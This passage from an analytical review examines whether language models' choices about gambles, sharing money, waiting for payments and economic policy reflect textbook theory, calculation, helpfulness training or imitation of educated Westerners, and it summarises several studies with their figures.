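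Few real people price gambles like that, but the solver in a worked exercise always does. If the model's image of an educated person came from such exercises, the reply is the textbook explanation with a character added. The character might still matter in practice, since a model playing an educated person should stop pricing gambles that way when asked to play someone else. Horton and colleagues' models made typical human errors when told that they were bad at maths. But a model that had learned to follow textbooks by default could have obeyed the same instruction, so that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

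## Could models be calculating rather than imitating?

If models calculate their answers, training in mathematics should change how they choose between gambles, even when they have read the same texts about people and money. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, tests this most directly. It compares reasoning models with conversational ones, and both with real people and a hypothetical agent that maximizes expected value.

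### Reasoning models and the expected-value agent

The study covered 20 models. Seven were well-known systems such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest were open models, including six versions saved partway through training. The researchers also recruited 360 Americans online. All the questions came from three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
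| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared once with gains and once with the same amounts as losses. Some questions stated the probabilities, as in the table, while others showed a history of past payoffs. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Each model answered the resulting 324 questions ten times. For each question, they recorded how often a model picked a given option, then correlated these rates with the expected-value agent's choices.

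For the three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation was between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. None of the seven leading models chose much like people. The highest correlation with human answers was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models' choices were further from people's than the conversational models' choices were.

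Reasoning models from different companies also made similar choices, with correlations above 0.8, whereas the correlation between a reasoning model and a conversational one was typically about 0.6 or lower. So an OpenAI reasoning model usually chose more like a DeepSeek reasoning model than like OpenAI's conversational model. This pattern is hard to explain by the culture of each company's raters.

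The human correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence of how people choose in general. Ge and colleagues modelled their gambles on classic problems, and they attribute the low correlation to picking problems that bring out human departures from expected value. The first pair of gambles is a problem from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with the amounts divided by 25. The second closely resembles another problem from that paper, in which most participants took the certain amount. On losses, the Americans split almost evenly, so there was little human pattern for a model to match. The instructions also differed slightly, since people read "choose the one you prefer" and the models were told only to respond with their choice.

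Because the problems resemble old ones, they can be used to check for memorisation. A model that repeated the popular answer from 1979 would take the certain 3,500. The expected-value agent takes the 80% chance of 5,000, so a model that matches it almost perfectly can't be reciting what most people chose.

Matching the agent on these gambles is weaker evidence of exact risk neutrality than a correlation of 1 suggests. Suppose a chooser maximises expected utility, and utility is the prize raised to some power, where a power of 1 means risk neutrality. Any power between about 0.73 and 1.24 produces the agent's choices on the three gambles with gains. A chooser with a power of 0.75 would therefore match the agent on all three, yet would pay only $51 for the 60% chance of $100. The square-root chooser from the earlier examples would differ from the agent, taking option B in all three pairs.

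The researchers' own estimates show the same problem. They fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices, with one parameter for this power and another for how the chooser weighs probabilities. For GPT-5.1, the best estimate of the power from gambles with stated probabilities was 0.87, but the published confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain it.

The questions with histories allow a more precise estimate of the power, because each history gave a slightly different gamble. The estimates from those questions were 0.99 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.98 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.01 for GPT-5.1, with narrow confidence intervals. The weights on probabilities were also almost undistorted. These three models therefore seem to have been close to risk neutral.

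### What training in mathematics changes

Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 can't show why they differ, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained them. Open models help because their developers release closely related versions. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs: the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B, and the "Instruct" and "Think" versions of Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the leading reasoning models, and the other version behaved like the conversational models.

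The table gives each version's fitted decisiveness when the question stated the probabilities. A value near 0 means the model chose almost at random, and 1,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, means it nearly always chose the option the fitted formula ranked higher.

| Model | Conversational: gains, losses | Reasoning: gains, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57, 0.01 | 1,000, 403 |
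| Qwen3-30B | 56, 0.01 | 726, 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215, 121 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Much of the difference therefore comes from how reliably the models picked the better option. The order of the options and whether the amounts were gains or losses also strongly affected conversational models, but barely affected reasoning models. People were closer to the reasoning models on both counts, so the conversational models weren't just showing ordinary human biases. Many of their departures from expected value look like mistakes, similar to the tendency to favor one letter that Buchanan and Foster found.

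These pairs are evidence against one form of the cultural-skew explanation. The two Olmo-3-7B versions come from the same base model, so they were initially trained on the same text, including any skew in it. That skew can't explain why one version follows expected value so much more closely than the other, though it might explain something they share.

Olmo's developers also publish versions from each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on written example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. On gambles with stated probabilities, the Think versions chose the same way after fine-tuning as they did after the final stage. Preference training changed little, which counts against raters' attitudes having shaped these choices, though developers can also build preference data without human raters.

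The later training stages may matter more with histories. After supervised fine-tuning, the decisiveness of Olmo-3-7B-Think was 22 for gains and 11 for losses. After preference training, it rose sharply, to 1,000 and 824. However, Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of the later stages across all the versions.

Developers fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from the Think model as it stood after the first stage, when it already chose almost exactly like the expected-value agent. After training as a conversational model, it did so much less reliably. If the model had learned a firm principle of maximising expected value, further training on ordinary conversation would not obviously remove it. A simpler explanation is that the Instruct model lost the opportunity to calculate, because it mostly doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, as the Think model does.

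Comparing the paired models can't separate that explanation from others. The reasoning versions have had more practice at mathematics, reason at greater length before answering, and may have been trained on exercises about the fair price of a bet. Any of these differences could produce the same result.

Asking conversational models to explain their choices should have helped show whether they calculate or imitate, because a model can work through a problem as it writes. A one-sentence explanation did bring most of them closer to expected value. But a mathematical explanation often brought them less close than the single sentence did, the opposite of what we would expect if they were calculating. The prompt may have caused this, since it asked for "A" or "B" plus the explanation, and a model that writes the letter first can't use the calculation that follows it. The researchers acknowledge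 that they didn't vary whether the choice or the explanation came first.

### When the probabilities are missing

The "DH gap" in the study's title is the difference between choosing from a description of a gamble and choosing from a history of its payoffs. With a history, a model saw 20 or 100 past payoffs, most of them 0, instead of a statement that an option has a 10% chance of paying 7. To compare two options by expected value, it had to average each option's past payoffs.

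When they saw histories, all seven leading models became less like the expected-value agent and more like people. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. The smaller open reasoning models also shifted sharply. People, by contrast, chose more like the expected-value agent when they saw histories, which probably explains why the reasoning models resembled them more.

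The calculation explanation predicts most of this, because averaging a list is harder than multiplying two numbers, and weaker models should fail first. It doesn't explain as easily why many models came closer to expected value with longer histories, since averaging 100 payoffs takes more arithmetic than averaging 20. Perhaps the models estimate how often each payoff occurs without doing the full sum, and a longer history makes the frequencies easier to judge. The histories took up only a small part of the text these models can handle at once, so running out of space is an unlikely cause.

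### Being "very bad at math"

If a model calculates its answers, telling it that it can't calculate should change them. Horton and colleagues did this in a simulation of an experiment that the economist Ryan Oprea published in 2024.

Oprea showed people 100 closed boxes, some containing $25 and the rest nothing. In the "lottery" version, the participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, so there was no risk and the only correct price was the expected value. In both versions, people overpriced small chances of winning and underpriced large ones, and did the same with losses. Economists call this the fourfold pattern, and in prospect theory it reflects attitudes to risk. Because the pattern appeared even without risk, Oprea argued that it comes from the difficulty of the problem. Critics replied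 that his participants had mistaken the mirror version for a lottery.

Horton and colleagues gave both versions to five models, with $50 at stake and 19 probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each model answered without a persona and as three different people: one "very bad at math", one average at maths and one a mathematical genius. This produced 15,200 answers in total. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, gave answers that differed from the expected value at high and low probabilities. The more capable models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek, mostly gave the expected value by default. They showed the fourfold pattern most clearly when answering as someone "very bad at math". In every case, the lottery and mirror answers were similar.

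The researchers argue that the models were neither reciting Oprea's paper nor answering at random. That paper became widely known only in 2024, the mirror version was new, and the simulation used different amounts and many more probabilities. They searched for published evidence that weak maths skills are associated with the whole fourfold pattern, but found only a weak link between lower cognitive ability and caution about gains. They also argue that if the answers were random, at least one model should have shown the pattern in reverse. They conclude that the models probably learned from everyday text how people handle hard problems.

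This is a good argument that the models weren't reciting that one paper, but they didn't need it. The fourfold pattern has been in textbooks for decades. A model that knows the pattern as the standard human error, and has to play someone who makes errors with numbers, could give that person the pattern without having read that the two are linked.

The argument about noise is weaker, because random guesses can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. Someone who gives the right answer half the time and otherwise names a random amount between $0 and $50 would, on average, price a 5% chance of $50, worth $2.50, at $13.75 and a 95% chance, worth $47.50, at $36.25. This happens because most of the range lies above the value of the first gamble and below the value of the second. With losses, the same guesses produce the other half of the pattern. Noise of this kind would never produce the pattern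 in reverse, so the models may have been imitating bad guessing in general rather than a particular human attitude to gambles.

The simulation also does not rule out the confusion that Oprea's critics suspected. Horton and colleagues reason that if the models had confused the mirror with a lottery, they would have done so regardless of persona. But someone who is very bad at maths might well misread the instructions, and a model playing that person might do the same.

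In the mirror version, $30 is the only correct answer for 60 full boxes out of 100, but in the lottery version a cautious person could reasonably say $20. In their default choices, the capable models answered both versions in much the same way, so they either had no aversion to risk or treated a question about their preferences as one with a correct answer.

### From a number to a price

Arithmetic gives a model the expected value, but no reason to offer that number as its own price.

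A model might answer $60 because it applies a textbook norm to its own choices. It might instead have a habit of treating questions as exercises, since training in mathematics rewards finding the one right answer. A model with this habit would answer $60 because the question resembles exercises with that answer, even without any norm about how people ought to choose.

The habit explains some results better than the norm does. It fits the models' similar answers to Oprea's two versions and the $6,000 that most models offered for a 60% chance of $10,000, where standard theory allows a lower price. Also, Olmo's Think models acquired their pattern in the first stage of fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate written answers, many of them solutions to problems.

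But a model that learned the habit from worked solutions is still imitating a kind of text. If those solutions included exercises on the fair price of a bet, that supports the textbook explanation. If they were about geometry or train speeds instead, the calculation explanation is still possible, but it also requires that models carry a habit from one subject to another. In the comparisons so far, researchers did not examine the training examples closely enough to tell.

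Ge and colleagues' results also narrow the earlier guess that models calculate when they name a price and prefer safety when they choose between options. Their reasoning models chose between options and still followed expected value, so the guess holds only for conversational models, if it holds at all. GPT-4o fits it, since it mostly priced Oprea's boxes at expected value but was risk averse when Buchanan and Foster made it choose between investments by answering with a single letter.

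### Training that changes attitudes and leaves the arithmetic alone

Two studies of other kinds of post-training, both with weaknesses, suggest that a model's attitude to risk can change without a change in its skill. That should not happen if skill alone determines the model's choices.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compared six small models at different stages of training. Two were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and two were the instruction-tuned versions of those models. Another specialized in mathematics, and the last had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All six scored as having an "average" tolerance for risk on a 13-question survey that financial planners use. Their scores differed more when the prompt used a bold or cautious tone. The instruction-tuned Qwen model's score ranged from 16 to 45, while the mathematics model's ranged only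 from 25 to 33.

The researchers then had the models choose between randomly generated lotteries and tried to predict the choices with many kinds of utility function. The table shows how often the best function predicted correctly.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 60% |
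| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74% |

This seems to contradict Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models the easiest to predict. The functions tried here included a straight line, which describes an expected-value agent, so a model that behaved like that agent should also have been easy to predict.

The choice of lotteries may explain part of the conflict. Some pairs had equal expected values, so an expected-value agent would have no reason to prefer either option. If half the pairs were like this and the agent chose at random in each of them, the expected-value formula would predict only about 75% of its choices overall. The mathematical model's figure is close to that, but the Qwen base model scored the same, so the figure isn't evidence of calculation. The 60% for the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs is too low for this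 explanation. A small model that has learned to reason from a larger one may just be erratic. The result is at least a reason not to assume that every reasoning model behaves like GPT-5.1.

In the second study, *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) looked at ethical training. They gave 50 models five tasks, 100 times each. The models described their own attitude to risk, rated it from 0 to 10, chose how much of $10 to bet, picked one of six investments, and divided money between an index fund and a government bond. The bet had a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Staking the full $10 gains $1.55 on average (0.33 × $25 − 0.67 × $10), so an agent maximizing expected value would stake all of it.

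Some models did, and others staked nothing. Even models from the same family differed widely. Since most models learn from much the same public text, text alone does not easily explain these differences. Calculation does not easily explain them either, though many of the 50 were small models from 2024 or earlier that may not have been able to work out the bet.

Ouyang and colleagues describe each model as having a stable attitude to risk, because the ranking of models changed little when they multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100. For the index fund, the baseline ranking explained 95% of the variation in the ranking at 100 times the stakes, but it explained only 45% for the six investments and 51% for the bet. The index-fund figure may be high partly because the question asked for a score from 0 to 10 whatever the sum, so a model that always answered 7 would look perfectly stable.

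Models with better scores on a public safety ranking tended to be more cautious, but safety scores explained only about 9% of the variation on the two tasks where the researchers highlight this link. To test for a causal effect, the researchers fine-tuned five models on 178 example conversations that promote harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. The effect was clearest in Mistral-7B, a small open model that had received little such training. Fine-tuning raised how often it chose the ethical answer of two from about half the time, no better than chance, to at least 95% of the time.

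| Task | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Stake out of $100 | 58.75 | 0 |
| Riskiness of chosen investment, 1 to 6 | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share in the index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier draft of the same work, found a similar shift in Mistral with a different bet. In the later version, a 10% rise in ethical scores reduced risk taking by 2% to 8% across all five models. Scores on an intelligence test changed much less consistently, rising by four to eight percentage points in three models and falling by four in GPT-4o and Mistral.

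That finding is the most useful one here for assessing the calculation explanation. The models became more cautious even though none of the training examples taught them arithmetic and their test scores stayed roughly the same. So a model's skill at calculation does not determine how it uses a number it has calculated. A general lesson about being careful and responsible can apparently change that, and this lesson does not come from economics textbooks or, in any obvious way, from educated Westerners.

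It is less certain how deep the change goes. Ouyang and colleagues report that it persists even when they instruct a model to love risk, and the fully trained Mistral staked nothing on the bet whatever they told it. But the version trained only for harmlessness staked $9.00 when told to love risk, more than the original model's $8.16, and $0.10 when told to avoid it. In the index-fund task, the fully trained version gave nearly the same answer under every instruction, between 3.4 and 3.9. A more cautious model should still respond a little to being told to take risks, so one that hardly responds at all may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The fully trained version's score on a test of recognising sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the fine-tuning damaged abilities unrelated to risk.

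## What do models choose when textbooks and educated people disagree?

Choices about gambles do little to show whether a model imitates textbooks or educated people, because the prices educated people put on gambles also lean towards the textbook's. Sharing money is the clearest test, since the textbook agent keeps everything while educated people usually give something away. Waiting for money and opinions on economic policy also separate the two, but less clearly, because education may bring people closer to the textbook there too.

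### Sharing money

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A narrowly self-interested player gives nothing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, cite earlier experiments in which people gave about 28% on average. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, divide 100 units. With no persona in the prompt, it gave 46.4%, close to the 49.1% it gave when told to be generous and well above the 22.1% it gave when told to be selfish. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, likewise found that most models favoured equal splits in such games.

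A model that gives away almost half isn't imitating the textbook's selfish agent, and it isn't obviously imitating educated Westerners, who usually keep the larger share. These models were more generous than educated people and so further from the textbook, whereas models' choices about gambles were closer to the textbook than educated people's were.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found the same excess in games where both players act. They adapted the instructions of a laboratory experiment with 112 people and ran GPT-4o through it 50 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and then the other does. In the trust game, the first player can invest money, which then grows, and the second can return some of it or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, the first player offers an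 equal or an unequal split, and both get almost nothing if the second refuses. The table gives averages over six sets of payoffs for each game, along with how often GPT-4o expected the other player to make the same choice.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's expectation of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when moving first | 30% | 97% | 53% |
| Cooperate after the other cooperated | 31% | 98% | 67% |
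| Cooperate after the other defected | 6% | 2% | 33% |
| Invest | 44% | 97% | 59% |
| Return money to the investor | 33% | 95% | 64% |
| Offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 61% |
| Accept the offer | 91% | 92% | 63% |

The second row is the best test of generosity, because the game ends with that choice and the player has no strategic reason to be kind. In one version, cooperating left both players with 45 points, while defecting gave the player 90 and left the other with 10. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 15% for people. In another version, cooperating meant giving up only 5 points. Half of the people cooperated, while GPT-4o's rate rose only to 98%. Lu and colleagues describe its choices as largely insensitive to payoffs. Its rate had little room to rise from 90%, but in the first version, giving up half the points should have deterred a player who considered its own payoff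 at all.

GPT-4o wasn't maximising the total payoff either, although it tended to do so in Charness and Rabin's sharing games. Two payoffs of 45 add up to 90, while payoffs of 90 and 10 add up to 100. It seems to have preferred equality, or cooperation for its own sake.

The last column shows that GPT-4o cooperated far more than it expected others to, whereas people's expectations roughly matched their own behaviour. This gap does not rule out imitation, because a model that always made the choice it expected from most people would produce nearly the same figures. In every row where GPT-4o expected more than half of others to make a choice, it made that choice at least 92% of the time. In the one row where it expected a third to, it did so 2% of the time. A defender of the cultural-skew explanation could therefore argue that GPT-4o copied what it believed most people do, but had too flattering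 a picture of them. The individual payoff sets fit this explanation a little less well. In one of them, GPT-4o expected 48% of first movers to cooperate and cooperated 94% of the time itself.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function with one penalty for having less than the other player ("envy") and another for having more ("guilt"). The weight on guilt was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Handing over a dollar costs a player $1 and reduces their lead by $2. A player with GPT-4o's weight values that reduction at $1.22, so they would keep giving until the shares were equal, while a player with the human weight values it at only $0.48 and would give nothing. *LLM economicus?* (2024), which fitted a similar function to ultimatum games, also reported more guilt and less envy in models than in people.

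The exact pattern depends on the prompt. When Lu and colleagues used the original human instructions word for word, GPT-4o kept cooperating even after the other player defected. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) also warns that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect how models share money.

### Selfish reasoning models and helpful chatbots

The results so far come mostly from conversational models. Lu and colleagues also tested the small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which almost never cooperated, invested, returned money or offered an equal split. The models did accept ultimatum offers, as a self-interested player would.

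The reasoning models' choices look like those of the textbook agent. Arithmetic alone couldn't produce them. The models must have learned the convention that players maximise their own points, and game theory exercises are a likely source. But most people in this experiment also defected, declined to invest and kept the investor's money. A model that copied the most common human choice would have differed from the textbook agent only in its ultimatum offers, where people divided almost evenly. The reasoning models' selfishness is therefore compatible with both explanations, while GPT-4o's cooperation fits neither in its simple form.

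Training in helpfulness may instead explain GPT-4o's choices. Developers reward chatbots for being considerate and putting the user's needs first, and a model could easily extend this behaviour to strangers in a game. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, where GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself even when its own stakes were high.

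Helpfulness training and cultural skew both predict that a model will share, but they predict different amounts. A model that imitates Western participants should give roughly what they give. A model trained to be helpful could give more, and the training could have the same effect wherever the raters lived. The amounts that GPT-4o and Llama gave away fit the helpfulness explanation better. However, none of these studies tested a model before and after such training, and that comparison would be much stronger evidence.

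Some of Llama's generosity may just reflect a tendency to answer "half" when a question asks for a division. In the trust game, where the first player decides how much to invest rather than how to divide a sum, it invested only 16.4% of its money. A model with a general concern for others should have invested more.

Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower that figure by changing the model's internal activity. They identified the components of that activity that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, then shifted them while the model answered. Investment rose to 43.2% when they shifted the components towards generosity and fell to 2.8% when they shifted them towards selfishness. The same changes barely affected the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so whatever sets its level of giving seems largely separate from its arithmetic.

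Lu and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o selfish by describing it in the prompt as purely self-interested, but it still cooperated often. They then fine-tuned it on what were in effect textbook exercises: 400 solved prisoner's dilemmas, each with step-by-step reasoning that ended in the most profitable choice. Afterwards, GPT-4o never cooperated as the second player, though it still always cooperated as the first and always offered an equal split. Worked solutions can therefore teach a model to choose selfishly, but any that GPT-4o had read in its original training had not determined its default choice.

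### Waiting for money

In standard theory, the choice between money now and money later depends on the available interest rate. Suppose someone can save and borrow at 5% and has to choose between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year. Even if she is very impatient, she should take the $1,250. She can borrow $1,000 today, repay $1,050 when the payment arrives, and still have $200 left.

Most people want a much higher return before they will wait. The median German adult in the study by Dohmen and colleagues required nearly 30%. People with higher cognitive ability required less, so a moderately patient model could be imitating either the textbook or educated respondents. Extreme answers are more useful, because a model that is far less patient than ordinary people resembles neither.

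Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found exactly that in GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4. They told each model to assume it was a survey participant and to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number later. The larger reward came between one month and three years after the smaller one, at one of seven yearly interest rates from 5% to 200%. Neither option paid out immediately, so a special preference for immediate rewards can't explain the results.

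A person who could save at 5% should have waited at the six higher interest rates, or in about 86% of the choices. Even someone who required 30% a year would have waited at the four highest rates, or 57% of the time. GPT-3.5 waited 22% of the time and GPT-4 16%. GPT-3.5's choices didn't respond to the interest rate, but GPT-4's did. When the researchers used US dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's estimated discount rate was 119% a year. At that rate, $100 in a year is worth about $46 now. Comparable studies of people had found rates between 4% and 30%.

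When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step, it chose to wait for the larger payment 34.5% of the time. In its written reasons, it often mentioned other ways to invest the money, which a textbook would recommend considering, yet it still turned down many returns of 50% or more. It may have learned the textbook slogan that money now is worth more than money later without learning to compare the offered return with what an investment would pay.

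The researchers also asked the questions in 22 languages. Some languages, such as German and Mandarin, let speakers talk about the future in the present tense, and earlier research had found that their speakers save more. GPT-4 was slightly more patient in these languages, with an estimated discount rate of roughly 183%, compared with 208% in languages like English that usually mark the future. This difference seems to reflect the people who write in each language. If so, GPT-4 was not applying a single Western attitude everywhere.

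But the difference between the groups is much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and any human population. The order of the languages also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again with step-by-step reasoning. Most of the languages without a compulsory future tense are also the languages of rich countries, including Denmark, Finland and Japan, so grammar may not explain the difference.

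Later models have required a much lower return to wait. Those in Erdem and Ashok's 53-country comparison typically required only 5% to wait a year. The change may be partly due to the question, which asked these models to name a sum instead of choosing between two. The lower return still fits the textbook and calculation explanations. It would fit cultural skew only if the models imitated people far more patient than those in the German study.

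A model's answers about waiting may also come from research on how people choose. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation about choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and an equal or smaller sum sooner. When the user asked how it had reached its answer, the model replied that a rational actor with no time preference would always wait, but that it had estimated the discount rate such experiments commonly find. It added that many people would find even one extra cent worth the short wait. If that account is true, the model had a normative answer available but instead copied people's choices as described in the research literature. But models' explanations of their own answers are unreliable, and this model may have made up its reason afterwards.

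Some researchers have also reported models that value the future above the present. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defines the value of a payment as λ(t) × r, where r is the amount and λ(t) is the weight the chooser gives to a payment delayed by t. For an impatient chooser, λ falls as the delay grows. If λ rises, the chooser prefers $100 next year to $100 today. Erdem and Ashok's discount factors above 1 would imply this preference, but their models' median answers contradict those factors.

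A reliable finding of this kind would be hard to explain. Someone following the textbook would take the $100 today and have $105 by next year. Educated people are more patient than others but still want some compensation for waiting. A model that calculated the answer would choose this way only by mistake. The best remaining explanation would be that models have learned a general lesson that responsible people think about the long term.

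Tests of rationality could reinforce that lesson. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a weaker tendency to discount the future as a sign of greater rationality. By that standard, a model that took $101 next year over $100 today would look more rational than one that refused, even if the $100 could have grown to $105 in savings at 5% interest. Training a model to do well on such a test could therefore make it more patient than it should be under textbook economics.

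### Opinions about policy

Economists and the American public disagree about many policies. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) put 19 statements to a panel of senior academic economists and to representative samples of about 1,000 households. The two groups' rates of agreement with a statement differed by an average of 35 percentage points. The table gives four examples.

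| Statement, in short | Economists who agree | Public who agree |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 100% | 55% |
| School vouchers would benefit most students | 51% | 56% |

These questions can separate the two explanations only if educated people without training in economics answer differently from economists. When Sapienza and Zingales narrowed the comparison to Democrats with at least moderate trust in markets, who resembled the economists in political views and trust, the average difference fell only to 30 points. That comparison doesn't isolate education, so it doesn't show how much schooling alone would narrow the gap. On the carbon tax, a model that copied the majority of educated laypeople would agree with the economists only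 if schooling raised support from 23% to above half.

Information alone does little to bring people closer to economists' views. When the researchers told people that nearly all economists preferred the carbon tax, support rose from 23% to 26%. Telling them that economists think stock prices are hard to predict lowered agreement from 55% to 42%. Many people rejected the economists' assumptions, such as the assumption that the government would return the revenue from a carbon tax, and a year of college wouldn't necessarily change that.

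Models agree with economists to some extent. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared the answers of 15 models with 45,983 answers that economists gave to 885 propositions between 2011 and 2026. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave the economists' most common answer most often, 65% of the time, and Grok 4.1 gave it least often, 45% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of that answer on a five-point scale for 97% of the propositions.

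These figures are less impressive than they sound, because a model that always answered "agree" would have done fairly well. Leaving out economists with no opinion, about 41% of the economists' answers were "agree" and 82% were within one step of it. The models agreed in about 60% of their answers but almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists chose 13% of the time.

The prompt also began by telling each model that it was an expert academic economist, so the results measure how well models imitate economists on request, not which opinions they hold by default. Coupé (2024), in *Revealed Preferences*, put questions from surveys of economists to ChatGPT and found that the GPT-4o version resembled an average economist, but found little evidence that its widespread use would bring public opinion closer to the profession's. This suggests that the resemblance was weaker on the questions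 where economists and the public disagree.

Gürdal and Torul found that models were less accurate on propositions that divided the economists. Accuracy also fell after 2019, but about three-quarters of that decline disappeared once the researchers accounted for the economists' disagreement and uncertainty. They conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. We would expect this if models imitated textbooks, since textbooks mostly teach settled points.

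Part of the decline, however, would occur even if the models imitated economists perfectly. An economist picked at random gives the most common answer 80% of the time when 80% of economists agree on it, but only 40% of the time when 40% agree and the rest are split. A fairer test would compare the models' accuracy with that of individual panel members on the same propositions.

A more direct test of memorisation gave mixed results. The panel publishes its answers, so a model could have read them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors increased abruptly for propositions newer than its training data, as expected if it had relied on remembered answers, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

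### Households' views of inflation

In the Bank of England working paper *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) compared GPT-3.5 with households. They had the model answer the Bank's survey as thousands of British people, each with a stated age, income, region and type of housing. They chose this old model because its training data ended in September 2021, before inflation surged. The prompts included recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else.

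In the survey for November 2022, people thought, on average, that prices had risen by 8.7% over the past year. The official figure was 9.3%. GPT-3.5's average was 10.8% at temperature 0 and 9.1% at temperature 1.5, the setting that best matched people's answers. Weighting each price rise in the prompt by that item's share of household spending gives about 9.9%, so a rough calculation could have brought the model into this range without any knowledge of what people believed.

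Other results look more like imitation of households. GPT-3.5 reproduced differences between income groups, social classes, and owners and renters, and it reacted strongly to food prices, as people do. But its answers for individual people had a correlation of at most 0.05 with those people's real answers. It also predicted that inflation would stay high two to five years ahead, while households expected it to fall. An economist would normally expect inflation to return towards the central bank's target, so on this question households were closer to the textbook than the model.

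Anesti and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with households and official statistics, not with economists. They found that it could track households' views on average when the prompt described a household. Gürdal and Torul found that newer models can often give economists' views when the prompt describes an economist. These results are evidence that models have learned about both groups, but they don't show which group a model follows without a persona.

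Even a model's default opinions would only partly answer that question, because an opinion about a policy isn't a choice. Whether a carbon tax costs less than car standards is largely a factual question, and a model can give the economists' answer because it has learned that the evidence supports it. Keeping $90 and leaving a stranger with $10 is a decision about what to value. People also separate their policy opinions from their choices. Economists differ from the public by 35 points on policy, but the economics students in the Swiss donation data were only seven points less likely than other students to give money away. A model could likewise support free trade for the reasons in an economics textbook and still divide every sum equally.

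## How can an experiment separate the sources?

An experiment needs more than one kind of question to show where a model's choices come from. Several kinds together are enough if textbooks and educated people differ from the average person in different ways on each. A simple equation makes this condition precise.

### Two weights

For each question, a researcher needs four answers: the average person's, the textbook's, the average among educated Western respondents, and the language model's default. Subtracting the average person's answer from each of the others gives its departure. The equation is

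model's departure = w_T × textbook's departure + w_E × educated respondents' departure + error,

where w_T is the textbook weight and w_E the cultural weight. A model that copied the textbook exactly would have weights of 1 and 0, and one that copied educated Western respondents would have weights of 0 and 1. Both weights would be 0 for a model that answered like the average person.

The numbers in this table are invented.

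| Question | Average person | Textbook | Educated Western respondents | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a 60% chance of $100 | $30 | $60 | $45 | $60 |
| Amount given away out of $100 | $30 | $0 | $40 | $10 |

On the gamble, the departures are +30 for the textbook, +15 for educated respondents and +30 for the model. Ignoring error, 30w_T + 15w_E = 30. Weights (w_T, w_E) of (1, 0) satisfy this equation, but so do (0.5, 1) and (0, 2). The model could be imitating the textbook, or imitating educated respondents with a departure twice as large as theirs.

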